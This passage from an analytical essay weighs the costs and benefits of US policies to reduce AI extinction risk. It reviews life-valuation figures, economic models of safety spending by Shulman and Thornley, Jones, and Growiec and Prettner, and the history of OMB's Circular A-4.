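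A bigger difficulty is that probability neglect can distort the payments. In Sunstein's arsenic experiment, the average payments of the Chicago students who read the plain description imply that a life is worth $71 million when the risk is 1 in 1,000,000, but only about $19 million when it is 1 in 100,000. US agencies mostly avoid this problem by relying on wages, but their figures are still uncertain. In 2021 the Department of Transportation used a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At the bottom of that range, the $10 billion rule would narrowly fail on the AI experts' estimate.

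It may also be worse for everyone to die together than for the same number of people to die separately. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may reasonably accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because a species can continue through children when individuals die.

The calculation counts only Americans, although extinction would also kill about 8 billion other people. If the US government valued each of their lives at just over $2 million, the $10 billion rule would pass even on the superforecasters' estimate. Counting them has a precedent, since the Biden administration included harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. Shulman and Thornley add that countries could share the cost of a measure that is too expensive for any one of them.

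The calculation also leaves out future generations. Jones considers a modest adjustment that counts as many future people as are alive now and triples the loss. That lowers the rule's breakeven probability to about 0.01% a year, still twice the superforecasters' figure. Counting everyone who might ever live could justify almost any precaution that reduced the risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could keep such a policy, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

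The danger may also be concentrated in a few years. If the superforecasters' 0.38% all fell within one decade, the yearly probability would be about 0.04%, and the $10 billion rule would pass. If the experts' 3% did, the yearly probability would be about 0.3%, and the $1 trillion slowdown would roughly break even. But officials can use these higher figures only if they can tell which decade is the dangerous one. Otherwise they have to pay for the rule during the safe years as well, so the average over the whole period is the right figure.

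### Economic models of spending on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley ran a similar test on a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimated that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

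The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains their guess clearly but adds no support for it. The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, largely for research, and they warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures for diseases. Their calculation is therefore a better argument for funding safety research than for restricting AI.

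Jones built a model in which a single AI catastrophe might happen at the end of a decade. In his central case, the risk is 1%, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%, and the optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. But spending nothing was best in a third of the simulations, and also in the central case if the risk was only 0.1%.

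These recommendations look far too high, even if a life is worth $10 million. By Jones's estimate, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, or $10,000 a year for ten years. But spending 15.8% of GDP would cost about $13,400 per person per year and remove only a third of the risk. The model seems to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although people would give up that consumption every year for ten years.

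With that corrected, his central case wouldn't justify any spending. Spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, would return less than half their cost.

That result depends on how effective Jones assumes the spending to be, which is as much a guess as the size of the risk. The illustrative $10 billion rule assumes that each dollar achieves about eight times what Jones assumes. Early spending could plausibly be that effective because the field has been small. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

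Growiec and Prettner's own model is about whether to build the technology at all. They imagine a planner acting for all of humanity who can keep ordinary growth of 1.75% a year or hand control to a very powerful AI. If the AI shares human goals, consumption might grow by 30% a year, and if it doesn't, everyone dies immediately. The planner should take the gamble only if the probability of extinction is below:

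1 − (value of the ordinary future / value of the fast-growing future)

The answer depends on the model's coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table shows the results when the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
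| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, in line with most studies of individual behavior, and use 1.5 as their baseline. At 1.5 there is a limit to how good life can get, and people today are already close to it, so even enormous wealth isn't worth much risk. Two people who agree that the chance of extinction is 3% could therefore disagree about whether to build the AI because one values extra wealth more, without either of them neglecting the probability.

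The 0.28% also depends on how far today's consumption is above the level at which the model treats life as no better than death. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year would still find life worth living on just over $1 a year. If the multiple were 50, the planner would accept a risk of about 9%. The right multiple is hard to know, but 47,000 seems much too high.

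Unlike any government, the planner can also reject the technology and be certain that nobody else will build it.

### How US agencies treat uncertain catastrophes

The main federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. It recommends that agencies work out a breakeven value when they can't put a number on a rule's benefits. OMB calls this threshold analysis and treats it as an aid to judgment, whereas Sunstein would use it to decide nearly all such cases.

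The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. Under the old version, agencies were supposed to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. The new one used 2%, with lower rates for the distant future, so preventing distant disasters looked much more worthwhile.

President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB did so in February 2025. Cordes, one of the 2023 version's eight peer reviewers, still described it as rescinded in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

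Agencies have seldom applied either version to disasters on the scale of extinction. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found no regulation whose public cost-benefit assessment tried to calculate the value of controlling misaligned AI, limiting pandemics or preventing bioterrorism. The Supreme Court has let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. Kuran and Sunstein worried that officials would spend too much on remote dangers that frighten the public, but officials seem to have ignored some of the largest ones.

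Phillips-Robins proposed that OMB tell agencies to estimate extreme risks and run a cost-benefit analysis, and rejected the precautionary principle as too vague to guide these decisions. Agencies would also have to explain their reasons in words, because multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss can produce almost any answer. This is a sensible safeguard for AI, where changing one assumption can reverse the result.

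Passing a cost-benefit test may no longer be enough for a federal rule. Trump's order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs by eliminating old ones where the law allows. Benefits don't count toward the offset, so the requirement could block a rule whose benefits far exceed its costs. The order exempts regulations related to national or homeland security, which could cover some rules on AI. Circular A-4 applies only to federal agency regulations, so the AI laws in California and New York did not have to pass its test.
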